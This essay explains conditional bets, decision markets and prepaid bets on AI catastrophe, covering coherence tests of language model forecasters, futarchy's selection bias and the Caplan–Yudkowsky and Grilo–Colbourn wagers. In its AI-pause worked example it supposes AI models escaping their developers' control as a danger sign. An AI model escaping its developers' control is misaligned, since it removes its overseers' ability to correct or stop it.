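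Traders might correct such a price, but they have to lock up their stakes until the condition is settled. Suppose a trader agrees with Ruth's 15% and could sell the $1 ticket at a higher price. To guarantee payment, he must deposit the rest of the dollar. If stakes are locked for four years without interest and he could earn 5% a year elsewhere, he gives up about 22 cents per dollar deposited. The right-hand column of the table shows the lowest price at which selling is worthwhile for him.

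| Credence in the condition | Expected cost of stating 50% instead of 15% | Price at which selling becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12.25 | 30 cents |
| 40% | $4.90 | 45 cents |
| 10% | $1.23 | 73 cents |
| 1% | 12 cents | 96 cents |

If a condition is unlikely, the market price could therefore stay almost anywhere between 15 and 96 cents without attracting a seller who thinks 15 cents is right. Paying interest on the stakes would solve this part of the problem. A sponsor could also restore the incentive for honesty with a larger prize, but a condition with a 1% probability would need a prize 40 times as large as a condition with a 40% probability would, and large prizes bring back the distortions from risk aversion.

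Another approach avoids the called-off ticket by asking Ruth for P(A and B) and P(B) separately and dividing the first by the second. Both answers will eventually be checked against an outcome, but the division magnifies small errors. If her P(B) is 1% and her P(A and B) is 0.15%, the ratio is 15%. If she carelessly reports P(A and B) as 0.35%, the ratio becomes 35%, and under a $100 Brier rule the mistake costs her less than a tenth of a cent on average.

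Rare conditions also slow down any test of calibration. A person who makes 100 conditional forecasts, each with a 1% condition, can expect to see one of them settled. Forecasts whose conditions don't occur can never be checked. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a forecast can be right about the condition that occurs and still be wrong about those that don't, where there is no outcome to compare it with. Ruth has stated credences for a catastrophe with and without AGI by 2030, and events can test only one of them.

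### Whether forecasters' conditional answers cohere

Coherence, unlike accuracy, can be tested at once by comparing a forecaster's answers with each other. People do well in some tasks and badly in others, according to *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*. A common error is the inverse fallacy, which is confusing the probability of A given B with that of B given A. For Ruth, the first is 15% and the second is 0.06/0.09, or 67%. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* also links this fallacy to giving complementary hypotheses probabilities that don't total 1. In an earlier study by Villejoubert and Mandel, people's probabilities for two such hypotheses, given the same evidence, totaled 0.916 on average. If Ruth priced called-off tickets for and against a catastrophe that way, Owen could buy both and make about 8 cents per dollar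 of payout if AGI arrived, and would lose nothing if it didn't.

Language models are easier to test than people, because researchers can put each question in a separate conversation, where the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from forecasting sites and news articles and generated related ones. One check was the product rule behind the called-off ticket, that P(B) times P(A given B) must equal P(A and B). Another was the law of total probability. They counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed the product check on 41% of the question sets from forecasting sites and 66% of those from news articles. It failed the total-probability check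 on 47% and 45%, respectively. It also failed on more than half of the sets that asked only about a claim and its negation, so its inconsistency was not specific to conditional questions.

Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, those that violated the product check more also tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. For the total-probability check, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. One possible reason is that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the total-probability check but fails the product check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. They also built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the checks they had optimised it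 for, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

Those models are now old, and the best current ones do much better when they are given the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and tested whether their answers obeyed the law of total probability. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the recombined one by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when he reworded the questions, typically equivalent to 7 to 9 points for answers near 50%. Within every model, the less coherent answers tended to be less accurate. Potash notes that part of this relation is automatic, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one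 must be far from the truth.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally break the rule for updating on new evidence, but that models able to reason at length and run code come much closer to following it. The models' clearest successes were in an invented world of protein experiments, where the prompt supplied all the probabilities and the models only had to calculate the answer, whereas a forecaster asked about AGI has to supply the probabilities too.

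Forecasts of real events are less orderly. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future stock returns and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against their answers. This ranged from about a fifth of a cent to 20 cents per dollar staked. For the most coherent model, it rose when the questions included joint events, such as two stocks both going up. Andrews and Sarkar didn't test conditional bets, but the price of a conditional bet is a joint probability divided by P(B), so a small P(B) magnifies any error in the joint probability.

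The effect of repairing coherence on accuracy seems to depend on the method. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a set of related GPT-5.1 forecasts and revise them together. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. A language model without the training removed all of the inconsistency but made the score 4% worse. Their method covers only claims and their negations, sets of exclusive possibilities, and pairs of claims where one implies the other. Enforcing the last of these would stop a forecaster from giving "AGI and then catastrophe" a higher probability than AGI, which keeps the implied price of a called-off ticket at or below a dollar but doesn't determine whether it should be 15 cents or 90.

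## Why a conditional bet does not show what an action would cause

The price of a called-off ticket measures how probable a bettor thinks an outcome is if some condition comes about. When the condition is something a government could choose to do, this probability can differ from how probable the choice would make the outcome. The difference can be large enough that anyone who follows the prices will choose the worse action, even if the prices are accurate.

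Suppose danger signs, such as AI models escaping their developers' control, have a 30% chance of appearing. The chance that governments pause AI development is 80% if the signs appear and 10% if they don't. If governments don't pause, the risk of catastrophe is 30% with the signs and 5% without them. A pause halves the risk in both cases.

| Danger signs | Pause | Probability of this case | Risk of catastrophe in it | Probability of this case and a catastrophe |
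|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 15% | 3.6% |
| Yes | No | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |
| No | Yes | 7% | 2.5% | 0.175% |
| No | No | 63% | 5% | 3.15% |

The probability of a pause is 31%. The probability of a pause followed by a catastrophe is 3.775%, and that of a catastrophe without a pause is 4.95%. If Ruth believes all these numbers, she will pay 3.775/31, or 12.2 cents, for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe but counts only if there is a pause. She will pay 4.95/69, or 7.2 cents, for the same ticket if it counts only when there is no pause. Both prices are correct, but someone who used them to decide whether to pause would conclude that pausing makes a catastrophe more likely.

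The prices differ in this direction because governments mostly pause when things already look bad. The signs are present in 77% of cases with a pause and only 9% of cases without one. To find what a pause would cause, Ruth has to use the same 30% probability of the signs for both actions. If governments always paused, the risk would be 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 2.5% = 6.25%. If they never did, it would be 12.5%. Statisticians write P(catastrophe | pause) for the 12.2% and P(catastrophe | do(pause)) for the 6.25%, where "do" means that someone imposes the pause regardless of the circumstances that usually lead to one.

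When governments behave as described, the overall risk is 8.7%. A government that trusted the prices and decided never to pause would raise it to 12.5%.

### Hanson's decision markets

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to inform decisions. In a decision market, traders bet on the same outcome under each available action, and the decision-maker compares the prices. Bets on the actions not taken are void. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* give the example of comparing the price of a bet on war if the United States moves troops with the price if it doesn't. The slides also include bets on a company's share price if it does or doesn't dismiss its chief executive, and on unemployment if the central bank does or doesn't raise interest rates.

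Hanson calls the idea futarchy when it is applied to governance. In its full form, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and the government adopts a policy when market prices imply that the policy would raise that measure. The attraction is that people can profit by trading on useful knowledge, whatever their rank or reputation, while those who are merely confident tend to lose money.

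### Dynomight's objection

In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger dynomight argued that, without further precautions, conditional prices can't be used to infer what an action would cause. Dynomight grants that these prices equal the true conditional probabilities, which sets aside worries about manipulation and thin trading, but argues that conditional probabilities alone don't reveal causes, just as correlations in an observational study don't. A gap between two conditional prices therefore doesn't show that the action makes any difference. Dynomight allows that the inference is sound if the outcome doesn't influence the action and nothing else influences both.

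Either condition can fail. Voters might demand a climate treaty because emissions have risen, and then even a treaty that does nothing would be associated with higher emissions. In a real market that used internet points, traders put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the traders probably expected a no-fly zone to cause escalation, but points out that a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people knew, and so more likely to take other risks.

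Timing helps with only one of these problems. If traders bet on a company's share price in two years, conditional on its chief executive being fired next month, the later price can't have caused the firing. But the firing might confirm a rumor that the new owner hates the executive and plans to wreck the company out of spite. Traders would then predict a lower price if the executive is fired, which would make even an incompetent executive look valuable. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, had already made the general objection, using an imagined futarchy that makes the wrong decision in the 2016 US presidential election.

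Dynomight argues that letting the prices settle the decision, so that nobody's private reasons affect it, doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a blogger reads appeals from banned commenters only if traders put the chance of reinstatement above 25%. The price is 30%, and a trader who thinks the true chance is 20% bets against reinstatement. If she is right, the price will probably fall below 25% and her bet will be void, but if she is wrong, it will probably stay above 25% and she will lose. Sceptics therefore have little reason to trade, and the price ends up too high.

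In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes a later example from dynomight that allows an exact calculation. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Traders buy tickets on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before the markets close, they learn which kind coin B is. After the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

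Before the announcement, a ticket on B is worth nearly a dollar. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the ticket will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. Suppose that, whichever kind of coin B is, the organiser has a probability α of flipping the wrong coin. A buyer who pays x then breaks even when

0.59(1 − α)(1 − x) = 0.41αx.

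When α is 5%, x is about 96 cents. It drops to 59 cents, matching the true 59% chance of heads, only when α is 50% and the organiser is choosing at random.

Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders. They all knew A was more likely to land heads, but according to dynomight, they bid the price of B far above the price of A. By the time the market closed, the prices ranked the coins correctly, because everyone then knew what B was.

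### Is there a flaw at all?

Hanson accepts that the coin prices are badly biased. He calls the problem "decision selection bias" and says he has discussed it since 1999. It arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and then influences the decision. His solution is to announce a decision just before making it and to let people who have the decision-maker's information trade. According to *Decision Selection Bias*, another of his posts, conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision draws on information that the prices don't reflect.

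This reply works for the pause. If traders see the danger signs before they bet, they will price a catastrophe at 15 cents with a pause and 30 cents without one. If they see no signs, they will price it at 2.5 and 5 cents. Either way, the comparison correctly shows that a pause halves the risk. The misleading prices of 12.2 and 7.2 cents arise because traders bet before they know whether there are danger signs, while governments decide after they know.

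Some defenders deny that decision markets have this flaw. If prices alone determine the action, danger signs can affect the action only by changing the prices. Someone who knows the final prices therefore learns nothing more about the signs from seeing a pause, so the conditional and causal probabilities are the same.

A related reply concerns the trader whose purchase tips the decision. Suppose the organiser will flip a coin only if its tickets close above 50 cents, and a trader thinks it has a 40% chance of landing heads. She might reasonably pay 45 cents, because if the flip goes ahead, other traders have probably discovered something encouraging. But she shouldn't push the price from 49 to 51 cents herself, because her own purchase would then cause the flip, and the flip would give her no new evidence about the coin. On this view, the prices of rejected actions may be very inaccurate,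 but traders won't bid an action into first place unless they believe it is the best.

Both replies are right about a trader who knows that the market is about to close. Dynomight's second coin example removes that knowledge. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close at once and an equal chance that traders learn what coin B is, so the close is as likely to come before the news as after it. An always-heads coin pays the buyer either way. An always-tails coin costs the buyer x only if the close comes first. The break-even price before the news therefore satisfies

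0.59(1 − x) = ½ × 0.41x,

which gives about 74 cents. That beats the 60 cents for A, so if the markets close before the news, the organiser flips the worse coin. Here the mistake costs only one percentage point. But the same calculation gives a price of 62 cents for a coin B with a 45% chance of heads, and the organiser would flip that one too.

Hanson proposes dividing this choice into steps. Just before each moment at which the organiser might act, traders would bet on three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. This removes the bias in principle, but it would be hard for a government considering an AI pause to do. The government would need a series of markets with enough traders in each, and its officials couldn't know anything relevant that the traders didn't, so one confidential safety report would bring the bias back. Letting officials and AI company employees trade on such reports would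 help, though outsiders may not want to bet against them.

Ruth has no reason to care, because 12.2 and 7.2 cents are the right prices for the bets she is offered and she loses nothing by using them. This is the main complaint in *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, which argues that traders can profit from betting on how well an organisation is doing while the organisation is harmed by the bad policies that result.

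### Lying about one action to win on another

Decision markets also give traders a reason to lie, even when no new information will arrive. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm became the first to analyse this problem formally. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, illustrate it with a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%.

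The market pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. Suppose it uses the Brier rule, scaled to $100. Raising A's figure from 60% to 70% then earns the expert $1 on average, but only if the manager hires A. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead cuts B's figure to 69%, the manager hires A and the expert earns the $1 on average. Nobody will test the lie about B. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that this kind of manipulation costs nothing afterwards, because bets on the rejected action are void.

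Othman and Sandholm proved that this is a general problem. When the decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can guarantee that honesty is the best strategy for every expert in the market, even if the experts consider only their current forecast and ignore later trades. They also showed that a suitable payment can make a single expert reveal which action is best, but this result doesn't extend to a market in which several people revise each other's forecasts.

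### Choosing partly at random

Chen and colleagues found a way to restore the incentive for honest forecasts. The decision-maker must give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the payment for a forecast by the probability of the action it concerned. If an action has probability d and a forecast about it would earn s on average when scored, the expert expects d × (s/d) = s. Because d cancels out, the expert gains nothing by influencing the decision.

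Suppose the manager hires the favorite with probability 90% and the other developer with probability 10%. Payments for forecasts about the favorite are multiplied by 1/0.9, and those about the other developer by 10. Improving A's forecast is now worth $1 on average, whichever developer is the favorite. Lowering B's forecast from 80% to 69% costs $1.21 on average ($100 × 0.11²). So the liar expects to lose 21 cents overall, while an honest expert expects to make $1.

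A decision-maker can't avoid this by giving an unattractive action no chance of being chosen. Suppose a government will certainly not pause, and two experts disagree only about what would happen if it did. Both would expect the same payment for any given report, because no payment can depend on the one thing they disagree about. So no scoring rule could make honesty strictly the best choice for both.

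As the random element shrinks, the stakes needed to keep experts honest grow. If an action has a 1% chance of being selected, stakes on it must be a hundred times their normal size, so a forecast that would have earned $50 earns $5,000. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's possible loss grows without limit as this chance approaches zero. Their result assumes that experts care only about their average winnings, which is unlikely when the stakes are this large.

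*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a version with ordinary tickets. If a government has a 1% chance of not pausing, a ticket on a catastrophe without a pause pays $100 instead of $1, and the buyer gets no refund if there is a pause. In the invented example, the ticket would sell for 12.5 cents and pay out with a probability of 1 in 800. Buyers can never lose more than they paid, but because they can buy any number of tickets, no fixed reserve is certain to cover the organiser's losses. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could cover some of those losses.

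The decision-maker also has to take the worse action sometimes. A 1% chance of not pausing adds 0.0625 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, or an average of one extra catastrophe per 1,600 such decisions. If a catastrophe kills a million people, that is an average of 625 extra deaths per decision.

The organiser can limit how often the action is chosen at random. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the organiser refunds all bets and the decision-maker chooses freely, and may follow the prices. On 20, the bets count and a coin flip decides the action. Tickets on a catastrophe would then sell for 6.25 cents with a pause and 12.5 cents without, matching the causal probabilities. But each ticket would count only 2.5% of the time, so traders would have little reason to research the question unless the stakes were 40 times as large.

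Hanson has also suggested randomising in one direction only, in a passage quoted by the LessWrong commenter vin. A futarchy would randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. Hanson's reason is that skipping a planned change does much less harm than making an unplanned one. Suppose governments did this with pauses, and Ruth could buy a ticket that counted only after a random rejection. The danger signs would be present in 77% of those cases, as they are when governments go ahead with a pause, so she would pay 24.4 cents. That is twice the 12.2 cents for a catastrophe given a pause, which correctly implies that a pause halves the risk. But Hanson's argument doesn't hold for pauses, because the random rejections would come mostly when the danger signs were present, which is when skipping a pause does the most harm.

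Randomising is much easier to accept when there are many small decisions. Dynomight imagines a funder with a hundred proposals for expensive medical and social trials. Traders bet on the results of all of them. The funder runs 5% at random to settle the bets, and then uses the prices on the rest to choose another 10% to fund.

### Avoiding the random choice

Several proposals let the decision-maker choose the best action every time. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose that the decision-maker keep one piece of evidence private, such as a test result, and pay experts for predicting it. Because the evidence already exists, the decision-maker can score every forecast whichever action she takes.

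In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the decision-maker has a private signal that is favorable with probability 2/3 if an action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An expert who thinks the action would succeed with probability p should therefore forecast a favorable signal with probability (1 + p)/3. The decision-maker can work backwards from the forecast to p. For example, a forecast of 63% means that the expert thinks success is about 90% likely. Wang and Pfeiffer report that simulated experts who learned by trial and error did about as well as a statistical model that had all their information. If the decision-maker has no evidence of her own, she can get it from an adviser who receives a share of her profits, or from two people whom she pays for giving matching reports, with a penalty for agreeing blindly.

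The method works only if the private signal is independent of the experts' signals given the true outcome, and if the private signal's reliability is known or can be learned from repeated decisions. Neither condition is likely to hold for an AI catastrophe. If a government's secret safety audit and the experts overlook the same risk, the experts will be paid for predicting the audit's mistake.

All these schemes also assume that experts don't care which action the decision-maker takes, but employees of AI companies would care a great deal about a pause. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a weather forecaster advising a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony outdoors, when a relative of the forecaster owns the indoor venue. The mayor can give the forecaster a reason to be honest again by adjusting the payment so that, added to the forecaster's private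 benefit, it makes a proper score. To do this she needs to know the size of the benefit, and Boutilier shows that uncertainty about it leaves the forecaster some room to lie. His solution also assumes that the choice of venue doesn't affect the weather, so it doesn't solve the problem of outcomes that depend on the action. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, still describe using markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

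### A market that chose studies to replicate

The best-known field test of a decision market is Holzmeister and colleagues' *Examining the Replicability of Online Experiments Selected by a Decision Market* (2024). They had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate, meaning that a close repetition would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the 17 in between, chosen at random. Every study therefore had some chance of being repeated, and those in the middle each had a 2 in 17 chance.

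Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated (83%), compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest (33%). If prices had been unrelated to replication, the top group would have led by at least this much only about 2% of the time. So traders sorted the studies well even though they knew their bets would help decide which ones the team repeated.

The experiment is a weaker test of whether a decision market can show what an action would cause. Choosing to repeat a study doesn't change whether its original finding was real, and the design has no equivalent of the danger signs. A direct test would need an action that affects the outcome, and enough randomly chosen cases to compare the prices with what happened with and without the action. A funder could run such a test on a few hundred grants, but governments won't decide whether to pause AI development often enough for a similar test.

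## Prepaid bets on catastrophe

If Ruth bets Owen that AI will cause human extinction by 2030, no odds are good enough for her, because neither of them will be alive to settle if she is right. Owen will never have to pay, so he can promise her a million dollars against her one. The bet would therefore reveal nothing about what either of them believes.

A prepaid bet gets around this by reversing the order of payment. Owen pays Ruth at once, and she repays him with interest only if the catastrophe hasn't happened by an agreed date. If it does happen, she has at least had the use of the money. In a 2012 Econlib post, the economist Garett Jones called this an "uninsurance policy", because the person who expects disaster collects the premium up front and pays out only if things turn out fine.

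### The break-even probability

Suppose Owen pays Ruth X dollars today, and in T years she owes him mX dollars, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Her credence in the catastrophe is p. Her real interest rate is r, meaning that a dollar today is worth as much to her as (1 + r)^T dollars in T years, after inflation, provided she is alive to spend them. In today's terms the repayment costs her mX/(1 + r)^T, and she expects to make it with probability 1 − p. She therefore gains on average if

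X > (1 − p)mX/(1 + r)^T,

which simplifies to

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T/m.

If Owen has the same interest rate as Ruth and trusts her to pay, he expects to profit when his credence is below this threshold. Two people whose credences lie on either side of it can therefore both expect to profit.

The threshold depends heavily on r. If Ruth has to repay double after 13 years, she needs a credence above 35% when r is 2%, but only about 6% when r is 5%. At 5.5%, money doubles in 13 years, so the threshold is zero. At any higher rate, she gains even if she is certain the world will survive.

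The terms can also be restated as a yearly risk. Doubling over 13 years is an interest rate of 5.5% a year. If Ruth's own rate is 2%, she breaks even when the chance of catastrophe each year is 1 − 1.02/1.055, or about 3.3%, which is roughly the gap between the two rates.

### Three bets on human survival

The best-known prepaid bet is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human values has ended the world before 1 January 2030. For the bet, the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

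Vasco Grilo, a donor who had become sceptical of spending on AI risk, made a larger bet with Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to be fatal. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028. Grilo's preferred recipient is an animal charity.

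Colbourn then accepted Caplan's terms as well. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colbourn $250, with Colbourn to pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan notes that he will double his money in less than four years this time, but also that AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

The table gives the credence that the person receiving the money needs in order to gain. It treats the 2026 bet as lasting a full four years.

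| Bet | Years | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% | Rate at which the threshold is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | 13 | 35% | 6% | any | 5.5% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | 3.67 | 46% | 40% | 29% | 20.8% |
| Caplan–Colbourn | 4 | 46% | 39% | 27% | 18.9% |

None of the three bets has come due. All of them promise double the money, but with r at 5%, Colbourn needs to be more than six times as confident of disaster as Yudkowsky did to break even. When discussing his bet with Grilo, Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%. At the same 5% rate, the bet is therefore worth €10,000 − 0.5 × €20,000/1.196, or about €1,600, to him. Grilo left out interest and estimated that the bet was worth nothing to Colbourn.

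Grilo did account for the interest he could have earned on his own money. Global stocks have returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900, so he reckoned he needed to get back at least 1.20 times his money, or 60% of the promised sum, on average. He expected to get back 90% of that sum. Since he put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, almost all of the missing 10% must reflect doubt about repayment.

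The prepaid bet is better evidence about the optimist, because he is paid in a world where he can spend the money. If Grilo cared only about the return, accepting these terms would show that he put the combined chance of extinction and default below 40%. That is a very loose bound on a belief of one in ten million.

### An expensive loan

When Caplan announced the first bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since he would not have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. He thought the bet was just a loan, apart from the public debate it might start.

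Sumner's point damages the break-even formula because Ruth's choice between the bet and a bank loan depends on the bank's terms, not on her beliefs about AI. Suppose a bank will lend her X dollars at a real interest rate R. She will owe X(1 + R)^T on the same date as in the bet, and nothing if everyone is dead. If X(1 + R)^T is less than mX, the loan is better for her whatever her credence, because both debts disappear in a catastrophe. If it is more, the bet is a cheap loan, and she should take it even if she expects no catastrophe.

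Caplan accepted much of this from the start. He described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and he thought rates were much more likely to rise above that than humanity was to go extinct. With inflation at 2%, Yudkowsky would owe about $259 in 2030, which is equivalent to a loan at 7.6% and not bad for a borrower without collateral.

Colbourn's terms were much worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%. Even at a constant 15%, he would have owed only €16,700, and that debt wouldn't have grown with inflation. However, the lender could have sold the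 cryptocurrency if its price fell.

Grilo answered that a person who wants money now should take the cheapest loans first, then take the bet once further loans are no better. This is right for someone who can't borrow any more at a good rate. But then we can't infer Ruth's credence from her acceptance of the bet without knowing how much she has already borrowed, just as we couldn't infer Smith's beliefs from one of his inflation bets without knowing about the other.

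Caplan says he has never met anyone who expects AI doom and claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thinks people who expect doom would obviously do this if they took their view seriously. How much they should borrow depends on their credence in doom. Suppose Ruth has $100,000 to spend before 2030 and another $100,000 to spend afterwards if the world survives. She can borrow without interest, and the value to her of an extra dollar in each period is inversely proportional to what she spends in that period. If she assigns probability p to doom by 2030, she does best when her later spending is 1 − p times her earlier spending.

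| Ruth's credence in doom by 2030 | Amount she should borrow |
|---|---|
| 20% | $11,100 |
| 40% | $25,000 |
| 90% | $81,800 |

Interest would reduce these amounts. Someone who claims to be 90% sure but saves normally for retirement has something to explain, unless no bank will lend to them. At 20%, the right amount to borrow is small enough that Caplan might not notice it.

### Money set aside for repayment

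Yudkowsky himself objected to Colbourn's bets on the grounds that money locked away for repayment does the pessimist no good. Suppose Ruth receives $100, owes $200 in 13 years and can earn 2% a year. To be sure of paying, she has to put aside $155 today, which leaves her with $55 less to spend before 2030 than if she had refused the bet. She never gets to spend the $155, because she either dies before the repayment is due or hands the money over with the interest.

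The same arithmetic applies to Colbourn. At 5%, he would have to put aside about €16,700 to be sure of repaying Grilo. If he had that much in cash, he could have given €10,000 of it to PauseAI himself and kept the rest. A commenter on Grilo's post made this argument to him.

One of Colbourn's replies was that he intended to keep about half of his assets for the long term anyway, because he thought there was about a 50% chance that the world would last that long. This is a reason to take the bet only if he can't easily spend those assets now. Someone who owns shares can sell €10,000 worth and, if the shares earn 5% a year, will be about €12,000 poorer in 2028, whereas the bet would leave them €20,000 poorer. A house or a stake in a private company is harder to sell in small pieces, so the bet may give its owner money they couldn't otherwise spend.

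He also expected his start-up and cryptocurrency investments to more than double if the world survived. With expected returns above 20.8% a year, the threshold for his bet with Grilo is zero, so he would gain by accepting even if he thought AI was harmless. Stein-Perlman had already said that such a bettor is betting on high returns to capital rather than on doom.

Colbourn's third reply was that money for PauseAI now was worth far more to him than twice as much in 2028. If so, the formula again gives a threshold of zero, because his r now reflects his judgement about when donations do the most good rather than a market interest rate. He holds this judgement because he thinks the danger is close, so his taking the bet is some evidence that he is worried. It can't show whether his credence is 20% or 60%.

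### Whether the pessimist will pay

Someone who expects the world to end has no reason to keep money for afterwards. Commenters on the LessWrong discussion *Betting on bad futures* objected that, under Jones's proposal, the believer will have spent everything by the due date, and the lender, knowing this, will refuse to pay. One added that believing in doom next year is itself evidence that a person is a bad risk.

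Doubt about repayment raises the threshold. Suppose Owen is certain that there will be no catastrophe but thinks Ruth will repay only with probability k. He needs km to be at least (1 + r)^T, so the smallest multiple he will accept is (1 + r)^T/k. If Ruth has the same interest rate and intends to repay, her formula then gives a threshold of 1 − k. If he thinks there is a 20% chance of default, she can't gain from any bet he will offer unless her credence in catastrophe is above 20%. So two strangers can hardly use a prepaid bet to express a disagreement between 1% and 5%.

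Jones's own figures show the same problem. He suggested that someone who gets $1 now should promise to pay $2 in twelve years if they can offer collateral, and perhaps $4 if they can't. With r at 5%, the first promise is worth making only if their credence in catastrophe is above 10%, and the second only if it is above 55%. If Ruth secretly plans to default, she gains at any credence.

Collateral protects Owen, but the set-aside objection returns if Ruth could have sold the asset and spent the proceeds. A house is a partial exception, as one commenter pointed out, because she can pledge it and still live in it. In *Betting on bad futures*, another commenter suggested that she could repay out of future earnings, which she can't spend before the end of the world. But bankruptcy law might release her from the debt before she had earned enough to repay it.

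Colbourn had difficulty finding a workable guarantee. He offered to bet up to $250,000 and to pledge a rental house in Manchester, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would have required him to lock up much more than he owed, in case prices fell. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums involved. This was enough for Grilo, partly because Colbourn's charitable motive made Grilo more confident that he would pay.

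In 2025, another donor made a similar deal with Colbourn through a legal deed for a conditional gift. The donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, as long as more than a billion people were alive on each date. Splitting the repayment gives the lender an early test of whether the borrower will pay, but it reduces the time the borrower has the money.

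### Deadlines and publicity

Ruth can be right about the danger and still lose the bet if the catastrophe comes too late. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2040, with half of that risk falling before 2028. Her credence for Grilo's period is 30%, which is below the 40% threshold at r = 5%, so she should refuse his terms. If she accepts them and the catastrophe comes in 2031, she will have paid €20,000 to someone who was wrong about the danger. Colbourn said he would have preferred a period of five years but accepted a shorter one to get the first bet of its kind agreed. Five years would have given him more time to be right and lowered the threshold to 36%.

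A prepaid bet doesn't need a deadline. One reader of Caplan's 2017 post described paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI without human values and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the chance of both happening below 1%. He might do so because he thinks such an AI would almost certainly be fatal, or because he doubts that anyone will build one while the reader can still collect. The bet doesn't separate these two beliefs the way a called-off bet would, because the reader doesn't get his $10 back if no superintelligence appears.

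Some bettors value the publicity more than the money. In the discussion under Grilo's post, Colbourn wrote that his "major motivation is signalling", meaning that he wanted to show how serious he was about the risk. He had hoped to bet against someone who wanted faster AI development, because a bet with somebody who broadly shared his values would attract less notice. Other commenters objected that bets made for this reason are a worse guide to what people believe.

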